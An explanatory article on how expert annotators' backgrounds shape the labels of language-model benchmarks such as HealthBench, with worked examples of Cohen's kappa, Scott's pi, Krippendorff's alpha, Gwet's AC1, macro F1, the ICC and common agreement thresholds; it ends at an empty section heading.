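# Expert-annotated benchmarks for language models: how annotators' backgrounds shape the labels, and what agreement scores show

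## What is an expert-annotated benchmark, and where do its labels come from?

A benchmark for language models (programs that produce text in reply to text) is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run a model on every task and report its score, which lets other people compare models. In arithmetic, a program can check each answer against a known number. Most questions that people bring to a doctor or a lawyer can't be checked this way, so the builders of benchmarks in these fields pay people with professional training to decide what a good answer is. A benchmark made this way is called expert-annotated, and the people who supply the judgements are its annotators, or raters.

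### From one question to a score

Suppose a patient tells a chatbot that they have had chest pressure for half an hour and that their left arm feels heavy. The patient asks whether this can wait until tomorrow, when a doctor's appointment is available. The chatbot answers that chest pressure has many causes, suggests rest, and says to go to an emergency department if the pain gets worse.

For a medical question, a physician might write that a good answer "tells the user to seek emergency care". This is a rubric criterion, a written requirement that an answer either meets or does not meet, and the rubric is the full list of criteria for a question. The question, the answer and the criterion together form one item, which an annotator labels "met" or "not met". Two careful physicians could disagree on the label if the answer recommends the emergency department only if the patient feels worse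 in an hour, since a patient who feels no worse would stay at home. The label that the benchmark finally treats as correct is the reference label, which many papers call the gold label or the ground truth.

For HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark. Some HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, and others, including one on emergency referral, apply to many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the HealthBench rubrics to grade the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, and about 30% of the criteria it applied described content that a good answer leaves out.

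The scoring rule then converts the labels into a score. In HealthBench, a strong result on one criterion can offset a weak result on another, so one wrong label changes the score only by that criterion's points. *ClinConsensus* attaches 30 criteria to every case and gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of them, so one wrong label can remove all credit from an answer near the threshold.

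Physicians cannot read every answer from every new model, so builders usually have a language model grade the answers. This automatic judge receives the item and returns "met" or "not met". Builders check the judge by comparing its verdicts with physicians' labels on a sample of items. Trust in every later score therefore depends on those labels, even when no physician has read the model's answers.

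### Three jobs for experts

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) surveys 591 publications that introduced text datasets and sorts the human work into production, annotation and evaluation. In expert benchmarks, production means writing questions with answers, annotation means labelling existing texts, and evaluation means judging what models produce.

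An expert who writes benchmark items must know the answer and foresee what a complete answer contains. In *Thomson*, a report on a language model for legal, tax and news work, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) say they told contributors to stay within their practice area and write only questions for which they had a clear expectation of the correct answer. Differences between writers show up as different rubrics rather than conflicting labels. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators agreed that every question and reference solution they checked was usable. But when they wrote rubrics independently, the rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two rubrics for the same question differed by 3.6 criteria on average. An agreement score for "met" and "not met" misses these differences because it only measures how graders apply criteria that someone has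 already chosen.

Labelling existing texts, such as sorting contract clauses into types, requires less invention and more discipline. The categories are fixed in advance, and the expert has to apply someone else's definitions consistently to hundreds of items, even when they would have defined the categories differently.

Experts who judge model answers have to read long, fluent text that they would not have written themselves, notice what is missing, and decide whether unexpected wording still meets a criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives typical rules. The annotator marks a criterion as satisfied only if there is affirmative evidence for it, exact keywords are not required, and an answer must meet every mandatory condition in a criterion that has several. These rules don't settle whether the chest-pain answer meets the criterion, because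 its referral does not cover the patient's present state. Annotating that benchmark took about 500 hours of skilled labour, which would cost roughly $24,500 at the going rate. This expense helps to explain why expert panels are small.

The same experts sometimes write a benchmark's prompts and judge the answers. For a comparison of complete AI systems, Chen and colleagues had 35 attorney editors write 3,035 prompts from their daily work and then judge anonymous answers side by side. Drawing on daily work makes the prompts realistic, but the same group's idea of good legal work shapes both the prompts and the judgments.

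### How builders produce a label, and where background enters

Most careful projects recruit annotators, write a guideline, hold a calibration session, have the annotators label items independently, adjudicate disagreements, and then release the benchmark. The annotators' backgrounds can affect the labels at each step.

Recruiting begins with deciding who counts as an expert, and people use the word loosely. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), an audit of machine learning papers, classified students fluent in English and Hindi as "experts / professionals" because they were labelling tweets in those languages. The 46 contractors in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) had at least a bachelor's degree in the subject of the documents they graded. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which describes the company Forum AI's methods, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues look for people such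 as tenured scholars, or journalists who have covered one beat for decades.

Selection can also continue after the work has started. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, a separate team could exclude annotators for failing attention checks or for low agreement with the others. The team excluded one person, and restoring that person's 14 reviews changes the main result only from 72.4% to 72.3%. However, low agreement can reflect an annotator's training in a minority school of practice as well as carelessness, and this measure can't tell the two apart.

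The guideline defines the labels and settles borderline cases, and its drafters decide whose practice becomes the standard. In the chest-pain case, emergency physicians might accept only "go now", while general practitioners might accept advice to phone a doctor the same evening. Annotators who follow either version will reproduce its choice, even if they would advise differently in their own clinics. Forum AI explicitly separates writing the standards from applying them. Senior figures, among them former intelligence directors and hospital leaders, explain their reasoning in interviews, which a small internal group turns into written standards. A largely different pool of experts then applies the standards without redefining them. Chen and colleagues cite a review in which 77% of evaluation guidelines from leading language-technology venues had at least one recurring flaw. One such flaw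 is an unwarranted assumption about what annotators already know, which leaves each annotator to fill the gap from their own training.

In a calibration session, annotators practise on examples and discuss their differences before the main work. Chen and colleagues recommend that everyone first label a small batch alone, with many difficult cases in it, and that the group then reconcile its answers and revise the guideline. Klie and colleagues report a meta-analysis in which more intensive training was associated with higher agreement. They add that experts need training too, since they may know the field without knowing the project. Calibration moves annotators towards a shared interpretation, which depends on who takes part and how much standing they have.

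*ShiJianBench* (2026), a benchmark for investment advice, includes a check of whether newcomers can apply its labelling guideline consistently. Two annotators who had no part in developing the guideline used it to label 30 episodes. Their agreement was 0.90 for logic and 0.78 for realism, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the original pair of annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is small, but the result is evidence that the guideline is clearly worded. It doesn't show whether the guideline sets a good standard.

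Next, two or more annotators label the same items without seeing one another's answers. Agreement should be measured at this stage, because the later stages remove differences. This is also where individual habits can affect the labels most, such as how much risk a physician tolerates or how much a lawyer expects a client to infer. Few annotators label each item. In the HealthBench data analysed in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), the median item had two physicians, so there was no majority when they disagreed.

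Adjudication settles disagreements between annotators by discussion or by a senior person's decision. Klie and colleagues found that most projects take a majority vote. At Forum AI a senior expert decides, but deep disagreements go to a larger group, which votes only if it cannot reach agreement. Chen and colleagues advise against majority voting and name a neutral expert in advance, so that a deadlock does not go to "whoever argues longer". Experts' backgrounds affect the label under all of these methods, because a vote favours the school of thought with the most panel members and a senior adjudicator favours the school that trained them.

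Finally, the builders release the benchmark with some description of how they made it. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract such descriptions for 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. Papers gave the annotators' expertise for 86.5% of tasks, but their language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for 18.7%. Studies that used people to evaluate model output reported less than studies that built datasets. The sample favours papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, so the true rates may be lower.

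### What "background" covers

Even the 86.5% is less informative than it sounds, because "expert" covers several separate facts about a person. The table lists seven, with a guess at how each might matter for the chest-pain item.

| Kind of background | What it is | Possible effect on the chest-pain label |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or degree | Formal training or permission to practise | Knowing the warning signs of a heart attack at all |
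| Specialty | The field within the profession | Emergency physicians meet the missed heart attacks; general practitioners meet many harmless chest pains |
| Years in practice | Length of experience | More remembered cases, and perhaps habits older than current guidance |
| School of thought | Position on disputed questions, such as acceptable risk | How firm the advice must be to count |
| First language | The language the annotator grew up with | How strong a hedged phrase sounds |
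| Country of practice | The health system, law and customs the annotator knows | What "emergency care" means and how patients reach it |
| Skill at annotation | Practice in applying written rules consistently | Keeping to the guideline against one's own inclination |

These facts do not always go together. Klie and colleagues describe professional contractors who are experienced at annotation without necessarily knowing the subject, while a distinguished surgeon may know the subject but have little experience of annotation. Chen and colleagues warn that cardiology, radiology and oncology are largely not interchangeable for labelling, and that the same is true of specialties within law and finance. Their own 35 attorney editors shared a job title but had varied backgrounds. About ten were senior staff and about eight were recent graduates, and while most had worked in United States jurisdictions,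 others had experience of Scotland, Canada or the European Union. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' scheme treats expertise, education, training, language proficiency and nation separately, but it does not score specialty or school of thought, so a paper could earn full marks without reporting either.

### Reliability, validity and the argument from agreement

If ten people measure a 120-centimetre table with a tape measure missing its first centimetre, they will all get 121 centimetres. Their measurements are reliable, meaning that repeated or independent attempts give the same result, but not valid, because the result is not the table's true length. Labels can also be reliable without being valid. If the guideline wrongly treats "go if it gets worse" as a referral to emergency care, every annotator who follows it will mark the criterion as met.

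Reliability still matters, because when two annotators give opposite labels to the same item, either at least one of them is wrong or the item has no single right label. Klie and colleagues therefore treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, makes the same distinction and notes that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, uses the term construct validity for a broader question, whether a high score indicates the ability that the benchmark claims to measure. Even if every label on a set of medical exam questions is right, a model's total score may be weak evidence of how it handles patients.

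The usual argument for expert labels is that qualified people made them independently and largely agreed, so the labels are good enough to grade a model, or to check an automatic judge that will grade models in the experts' place. Chen and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they write that their judge is "only as trustworthy as the gold answers" and then say that high agreement among annotators makes its results meaningful.

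In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) also rely on expert consensus. They chose five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine because each had a full guideline and labels that human experts had agreed on. They scored six then-current language models against those labels and interpreted the errors as a gap between models and human experts. Under this design, the experts score 100% by construction, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong wherever the reference label is wrong.

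The argument assumes that nothing the annotators share, whether training, guidelines or country, pushes them all towards the same wrong label. People who use the argument seldom state this assumption. James gives a reason to doubt it, since a homogeneous group of experts may agree closely while amplifying the biases its members share.

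## How is agreement between annotators calculated?

Researchers use several measures of agreement between annotators, and these can give very different results. For the same 100 labelled clauses, one measure can be 0.32 and another 0.81. Both figures come from chance-corrected statistics, which compare the annotators' agreement with the agreement expected by chance. The figures differ because the two statistics model chance differently. The best-known chance-corrected statistic is kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) reviews its many extensions.

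### Observed agreement

Suppose two lawyers read the same 100 contract clauses and independently decide whether each one meets the criterion "states a cap on the supplier's liability". Table A shows the counts of their labels.

| Table A | Lawyer 2: met | Lawyer 2: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer 1: met | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Lawyer 1: not met | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Observed agreement is the share of clauses with the same label from both lawyers, which is (45 + 40) / 100 = 0.85.

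Annotators must work independently for an agreement score to count as evidence of reliability. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey by Artstein and Poesio, gives two more conditions from the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff: written instructions fixed in advance and stated criteria for choosing annotators. Experts who have worked on a project for years may agree because they know what the researchers are looking for. In that case, other experts who had only the guideline could not reproduce the labels.

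Even when annotators work independently, an agreement of 0.85 is hard to interpret without knowing how the labels were distributed. Two people who label at random, using each label equally often, will agree on about half the items if there are two labels and a third if there are three. Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the others. If two annotators each mark 95% of items "met" without looking, they will agree on about 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

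### Cohen's kappa

Most chance-corrected statistics share one formula. Let O be observed agreement and E the agreement expected by chance. The most that annotators could achieve beyond chance is 1 − E, and what they did achieve beyond chance is O − E. The statistic is the ratio of the two:

(O − E) / (1 − E)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

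Cohen's kappa uses a chance model in which each annotator assigns each label at their own overall rate, regardless of the item. In Table A, lawyer 1 marks 50% of clauses "met" and lawyer 2 marks 55%. By chance they would both say "met" on 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275 of clauses and both say "not met" on 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225. So E is 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. The chance model only supplies a baseline and doesn't imply that the lawyers were guessing. Other agreement statistics use different baselines.

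An older and simpler statistic, S, assumes that annotators choosing by chance would use all labels equally often, so E is 1 divided by the number of labels. S is also 0.70 for Table A. Artstein and Poesio point out that a researcher can raise S by adding labels that nobody uses. With a third label that neither lawyer chose, S for the same 100 clauses would be 0.78.

### Scott's pi and the effect of a leniency difference

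William Scott's pi, from 1955, calculates chance agreement as if all annotators had the same rate for each label, estimated by pooling their labels. The two lawyers in Table A assigned "met" 105 times out of 200, a rate of 0.525. E is therefore 0.525² + 0.475² = 0.501, and pi is 0.70, almost the same as kappa.

Kappa and pi give different values when one annotator is more lenient than the other. In Table C, lawyer 2 accepts indirect wording as a liability cap and lawyer 1 does not, so lawyer 2 is the one who marks a cap in every disagreement.

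| Table C | Lawyer 2: met | Lawyer 2: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer 1: met | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lawyer 1: not met | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two lawyers agree on 70 of the 100 clauses, so observed agreement is 0.70. One marked 40 clauses "met" and the other marked 70, so kappa's expected agreement is 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.46, which makes kappa 0.44. Pi pools the labels into a common rate of 0.55, so its expected agreement is 0.505 and pi is 0.39. If the 30 disagreements had split evenly, 15 each way, both lawyers would have marked 55 clauses "met", and both statistics would have been 0.39. When observed agreement and the common rate stay the same, a consistent difference in leniency therefore raises kappa and leaves pi unchanged.

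Some statisticians call this a paradox, since annotators seem to get a higher kappa for being unlike each other. Artstein and Poesio think the complaint is overstated. In their account, kappa moves part of the disagreement that comes from leniency into the baseline, and whether that is desirable depends on what the researcher wants to know. Often a few annotators label a sample twice, and then different people each label part of the rest. The researcher then wants to know whether other annotators following the same procedure would give the same labels, so a difference in leniency is a real defect. Pi is the better choice in this case because it counts that difference in full.

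Kappa is more informative about the labels on which two particular people agree. Artstein and Poesio give the example of an investor with two analysts, an optimist who tends to say "buy" and a pessimist who tends to say "sell". The two seldom agree, but when both say "buy", their advice deserves more confidence than the same advice from two like-minded analysts.

The gap is usually small, and it shrinks as the number of annotators grows. When Artstein and Poesio compared the two approaches on labels from 18 annotators, the results never differed beyond the third decimal place. But the choice can matter for the many expert benchmarks that have only two annotators per item.

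### More annotators and missing labels: Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

With three or more annotators, some may agree on an item while others don't, so Joseph Fleiss proposed in 1971 to count the pairs that agree. If three lawyers label a clause "met", "met" and "not met", one of the three possible pairs agrees, and the clause scores 0.33. If five lawyers split four to one, six of the ten pairs agree, and the clause scores 0.60. Observed agreement is the average of these scores over all clauses.

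Fleiss calculated expected agreement from the pooled labels of all annotators, as Scott did. If 30% of those labels are "met" and 70% are "not met", expected agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Fleiss called the statistic kappa, which is confusing because with two annotators it equals Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. A paper that reports "kappa" for a panel of five physicians has probably used Scott's model of chance rather than Cohen's, and may not specify which. Fleiss' formula also requires the same number of labels for every item.

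Krippendorff's alpha drops that requirement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, describes it as a coefficient for any number of observers or measuring instruments, and as a guide to how far the resulting data can be trusted. Its formula uses disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For two unordered labels, expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the whole pool, without replacement, differ. Table C has 110 "met" and 90 "not met" labels, so expected disagreement is (2 × 110 × 90) / (200 × 199) = 0.497. Observed disagreement is 0.30, so alpha is 1 − 0.30 / 0.497 = 0.40.

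James says that for two annotators with unordered labels and nothing missing, alpha is mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa. That is a mistake, as Table C shows, where kappa is 0.44. Alpha is pi with a correction for small samples. If N is the total number of labels, then

alpha = 1 − (1 − pi) × (N − 1) / N

With 200 labels the correction barely matters, and as N grows alpha and pi converge.

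Alpha suits many expert projects because busy specialists rarely all label the same items. It compares pairs of labels within each item, so it can use any item with two or more labels and omits those with only one.

### Partial disagreements and weighted kappa

Kappa and pi count all disagreements equally, though some are worse than others. If a rubric allows "met", "partly met" and "not met", two physicians who choose "met" and "partly met" disagree less than two who choose "met" and "not met". In 1968 Cohen published a weighted kappa, in which the researcher assigns each kind of disagreement a weight according to how serious it is.

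In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements, requests for information, and checks, with checks placed between the other two types. The annotators disagree on 12 utterances. Six of these disagreements are between statement and request, with a weight of 1, and six are between request and check, with a weight of 0.5, so the weighted observed disagreement is (6 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.09. The weighted disagreement expected by chance, calculated from how often each annotator used each label, is 0.49. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.09 / 0.49 = 0.82, compared with 0.80 without weights.

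Many researchers square the distances instead, so that a disagreement halfway along the scale counts as 0.25. That would raise the figure for the same utterances only slightly, to 0.83, but the effect can be larger when annotators rarely choose opposite ends of a scale. Alpha also accepts weights, through a distance function that the researcher chooses. A weighted result is difficult to judge unless the paper reports the weights.

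### The prevalence paradox

Now suppose the two lawyers label clauses from a firm's standard contracts, nearly all of which contain a liability cap.

| Table B | Lawyer 2: met | Lawyer 2: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer 1: met | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Lawyer 1: not met | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They still agree on 85 clauses and disagree on 15, but expected agreement is now 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78, so kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32. Only the prevalence of "met" has changed much. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this pattern of high observed agreement and low kappa in 1990, and people now call it the prevalence paradox.

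*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives a more extreme example, in which two raters both find a trait in 118 of 125 people and disagree about the other 7. Observed agreement is 0.944, but pi is −0.03. Gwet considers this pi value clearly wrong for raters who agree so often.

Gwet also shows why this happens, using a model in which each rater is equally accurate whether the trait is present or absent. If both raters are right 90% of the time, kappa is 0.64 when half the items have the trait, 0.39 when 90% have it, and 0.25 when 95% have it. Kappa falls even though the raters' accuracy stays the same, so it is a poor measure of their skill.

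Artstein and Poesio accept the arithmetic and defend the result. They define reliability to include the ability to tell the categories apart. When nearly every item belongs to one category, annotators can agree often without telling them apart, so the test is whether they agree on the rare label. When that label is very rare, kappa and pi come close to measuring this agreement. In Gwet's table, the two raters never agreed that a person lacked the trait, which was the rare label.

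The same model of 90% accurate raters supports this defence. If 900 of 1,000 items meet a criterion, an annotator who is right 90% of the time will wrongly mark 90 of those 900 "not met" and correctly mark 90 of the other 100 "not met", so half of the "not met" labels will be wrong. The annotator is as accurate as before, but the "not met" labels are less reliable, and a benchmark relies on them to find answers that left out something important.

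However, most of the labels in such a dataset are right. Artstein and Poesio calculate that if a category really holds 95% of items, and two annotators each assign 95% of items to it at random, they would agree on the correct label for at least 85.7% of items. A low kappa on a lopsided criterion therefore does not mean that most of the labels are wrong, and it could mislead a reader who cares only about the overall error rate.

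### Does Gwet's AC1 repair the paradox or hide it?

Gwet's alternative, AC1, uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet's model assumes that an annotator labels some items correctly and with certainty, and the rest at random. Chance agreement happens when two annotators agree and at least one of them labelled at random. Its probability is the probability that at least one labels at random, multiplied by the probability that they agree when this happens.

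Gwet sets the second of these factors at one half, because a random label is as likely to be "met" as "not met". Nobody can observe how often annotators label at random, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels divide. If p is the pooled rate of "met", the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which equals 1 for an even split and 0 when everyone always uses one label. Multiplying by one half gives

E = 2p(1 − p)

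In Table A, p is 0.525, E is 0.499 and AC1 is 0.70, the same as kappa. In Table B, p is 0.875, so E is 0.219 and AC1 is (0.85 − 0.219) / (1 − 0.219) = 0.81. The table below compares the statistics.

| Statistic | What annotators would do by chance | Table A | Table B | Table C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | No chance model | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| S | Use all labels equally often | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
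| Cohen's kappa | Each keep their own rate for each label | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Scott's pi | All share the pooled rate | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As pi, corrected for sample size | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Toss a fair coin, but only on some items | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two independent annotators with the same rate p would disagree. On their reading, AC1 subtracts an expected disagreement where kappa subtracts an expected agreement. As a result, for a fixed observed agreement, kappa falls as one label becomes more common, while AC1 rises.

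They illustrate this with two raters who each mark 90% of items positive and never agree on a negative one. The raters agree on 80% of items, the lowest possible figure at those rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. If the raters instead labelled independently at the same rates, kappa would be 0 by definition and AC1 would be 0.78.

Gwet defends AC1 as less biased than kappa, but Vach and Gerke reply that Gwet measures the bias against a "true" value defined within AC1's own model. Their reply seems fair, because the defence only supports AC1 if one accepts its model, in which each label is either certain or random. AC1 also assumes that unsure annotators choose each label with equal probability, which is doubtful for experts. A lawyer who is unsure about a clause in a set of standard contracts would probably choose "met", because the clauses usually do meet the criterion. Two unsure lawyers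 would then often agree by default, and AC1 would count much of that as real agreement.

AC1 also changes with prevalence under Gwet's own model. For the two raters who are right 90% of the time, it rises from 0.64 when half the items have the trait to 0.74 when 90% do, and only S stays at 0.64.

For expert benchmarks, AC1 seems to hide the problem more than it fixes it. Of the 20 clauses in Table B that at least one lawyer marked "not met", both lawyers marked only 5 that way. A reader couldn't tell this from an AC1 of 0.81. A kappa of 0.32 does reflect the disagreement, although it could lead a reader to underrate the lawyers. The table's four counts give more information than either number and take up only one line in a paper.

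### Agreement on each label, and macro F1

Cicchetti and Feinstein's remedy was to report agreement separately for each label. Agreement on "met" is twice the number of clauses that both lawyers marked "met", divided by the total number of "met" labels the two lawyers assigned. In Table B this is (2 × 80) / (85 + 90) = 0.91. For "not met" it is (2 × 5) / (15 + 10) = 0.40.

These figures are identical to F1 scores, which machine-learning researchers use to compare a program's labels with reference labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares, an average that stays low if either share is low. The first is the share of the program's "met" labels that match the reference, and the second is the share of the reference's "met" labels that the program found. Macro F1 is the simple average of the F1 scores for the different labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Builders of benchmarks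 with "met" and "not met" labels use macro F1 to compare an automatic judge with physicians, or one physician with another. For Table B, macro F1 is (0.91 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.66.

With two labels, macro F1 over a set of items has an exact relation to Scott's pi:

macro F1 = (1 + pi) / 2

For Table B, (1 + 0.314) / 2 = 0.657. Chance-level agreement, by Scott's definition, therefore gives a macro F1 of 0.5, not 0. A judge with a macro F1 of 0.70 against physicians has a pi of only 0.40. Macro F1 is also sensitive to prevalence, because pi is. Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, warns that F-measures and accuracy are not meaningful for comparing systems unless the researcher controls for prevalence and for how often each system uses each label.

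Macro F1 is low for a judge that gives every item the same label. Suppose a judge marks every clause in Table B "met", and lawyer 2's labels are the reference. Observed agreement is 0.90, but F1 is 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.47.

Researchers use F1 differently when experts highlight passages, for example when lawyers mark where a contract limits liability. Chance correction needs a fixed list of items, and there isn't one here because almost any stretch of text could be a passage. James explains that the usual method treats one annotator's passages as the reference and scores the other's against them. An exact-match rule gives no credit if the second annotator's passage starts one word later.

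### Ratings on a scale: the intraclass correlation

When experts give scores, say from 0 to 10, exact matches are too strict a test of agreement. The intraclass correlation (ICC) instead measures the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between the items. The rest comes from the annotators and from unexplained error. Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss set out its main forms in 1979.

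Suppose two physicians score five chatbot answers. The first gives 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the second gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. They rank the answers identically, but the second always scores two points lower. The variance between answers is 2.5, the variance between physicians due to their difference in leniency is 2, and the error variance is 0.

The ICC for consistency excludes the leniency difference, so it is 2.5 / 2.5 = 1. The ICC for absolute agreement includes it, so it is 2.5 / (2.5 + 2) = 0.56. A paper could report either value for the same ten scores.

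Consistency is enough if every physician scores every model and the researchers only want to rank the models, since a strict physician lowers every model's score equally. Absolute agreement matters if the score itself has consequences, such as when answers need 6 points to count as safe. With that threshold, the first physician passes three of the five answers and the second passes one.

James lists the forms that Shrout and Fleiss distinguished:

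- ICC(1) is for studies in which different annotators score different items. It can't separate leniency from error, and for the physicians above it is 0.43.
- ICC(2) treats the annotators as a sample from a larger group and measures absolute agreement, which gives the 0.56.
- ICC(3) treats the annotators as the only ones of interest and measures consistency, which gives the 1.00.

Each form of the ICC also has a version for the average of several annotators' scores, which gives a higher value. For two physicians, ICC(2) rises from 0.56 to 0.71. The label "ICC" alone therefore doesn't specify which form was used or whether the value refers to one annotator or to the average of several.

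Alpha belongs to the same family. Artstein and Poesio derive it from the analysis of variance as 1 minus the ratio of the variance within items to the total variance. With squared differences as the distance, alpha for the two physicians is 0.40, so it counts a difference in leniency as disagreement, as it also does with the labels "met" and "not met".

The ICC does not model random labelling, but it has its own version of the prevalence paradox. Because it is a share of variance, it falls when the items are alike. If the physicians had scored only the three middle answers, with the same difference of two points, the variance between answers would be 1 and the ICC for absolute agreement would be 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.33. A low ICC on a set of uniformly good answers may only reflect how similar the answers are.

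### Confidence intervals

Agreement scores depend on which items are sampled. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of 0.56 to 0.84 in Table A and 0.06 to 0.58 in Table B. The interval for Table B is much wider because kappa there depends on a few "not met" labels. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's rule of thumb that each label should be common enough in the sample to produce at least five agreements by chance. In Table B, both lawyers would choose "not met" by chance on 0.125² = 1.6% of clauses, so they would need to label about 320 clauses to satisfy the rule, but they labelled only 100.

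Some papers report a p-value, which shows only that the agreement is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Cohen called this trivial, since researchers expect expert annotators to do much better than chance. James prefers confidence intervals because a p-value doesn't show how precise the estimate is.

Krippendorff recommends bootstrapping to estimate a confidence interval for alpha. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates alpha. After repeating this a few thousand times, the researcher uses the range that contains the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

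A bootstrap that draws single items treats their labels as independent evidence, so its confidence interval comes out too narrow when the labels are linked. In a medical benchmark, for example, physicians may apply ten criteria to one answer, and two physicians who read the patient's situation differently may disagree on several of those criteria at once. Clauses from the same contract are similarly linked by their shared drafting style and definitions. Drawing whole conversations or documents, and keeping all the items inside each one, fixes this problem.

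A confidence interval for agreement can be much too narrow if it ignores that items come in groups. Suppose two lawyers label 1,000 clauses, 20 from each of 50 contracts, and the correlation between agreeing on one clause and agreeing on another in the same contract is 0.2. The usual formula for clustered samples multiplies the variance of observed agreement by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8. The correct interval is then 2.2 times as wide as one that ignores the contracts, and the 1,000 clauses give about as much information as 208 independent ones.

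An interval built by resampling whole documents shows how the agreement score might vary if the same two lawyers labelled other contracts. It does not cover the effect of using two different lawyers, which a study with only two annotators has almost no data to estimate.

### Where the usual thresholds come from

Papers usually describe the final score with a word such as "substantial". For kappa, these words come from Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 divided the scale into steps of 0.2: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. They offered no evidence for these cut-offs and called them arbitrary.

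Krippendorff's cut-offs for alpha come from content analysis and are stricter. Values above 0.80 count as good reliability, and values between 0.667 and 0.80 allow only tentative conclusions. Jean Carletta brought these cut-offs into language technology research in 1996, and many researchers in the field have since treated 0.67 as a pass mark. Artstein and Poesio trace how this happened. Krippendorff's original wording about the lower figure was very cautious, and he later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

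Many researchers interpret the ICC using bands that Cicchetti published in 1994 for psychological tests: poor below 0.40, fair up to 0.59, good up to 0.74, and excellent from 0.75. Terry Koo and Mae Li proposed stricter bands in 2016, reserving "excellent" for values above 0.90. An ICC of 0.78 is therefore excellent under Cicchetti's bands but good under Koo and Li's. Agreement between the two physicians with the constant two-point difference is fair or excellent under Cicchetti's bands, depending on which form of the ICC the paper uses.

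None of these schemes takes into account how a benchmark's labels will be used, and the same word can describe very different situations. Table B is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" if a researcher applies Landis and Koch's words to AC1. Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should do this, because Landis and Koch proposed the words for kappa, and AC1 is usually higher. The practice is still common, and they trace it partly to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), a study of nine raters and 67 patients that Gwet co-authored. It applied the words to AC1, and many later papers followed it.

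The number of labels also affects which band a result falls into. Suppose two annotators are each right 85% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the wrong labels. With two equally common labels, their kappa is 0.49, which is "moderate" and well below Krippendorff's lower cut-off. With ten equally common labels, it is 0.69, which is "substantial" and above the cut-off, although their accuracy is the same. Artstein and Poesio conclude that deciding how much agreement is enough remains "little more than a black art".

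## Do trained specialists label differently from people without the training?

An agreement score describes one group of annotators, so it can't show how another group would have labelled the same items. Builders of expert benchmarks usually assume that people without the training would label them differently. Tseng and colleagues, for example, left crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) out of their comparison because such workers might not label specialised data well, but they did not test this. Training could lead specialists to choose different labels, for example by judging an answer unsafe that lay readers find reassuring. It could also make specialists vary less from person to person, even if both groups choose the same label on average. There is good evidence that specialists choose different labels for some tasks. It is less clear that they vary less, and in some studies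 they varied more.

### Pooled labels from non-experts

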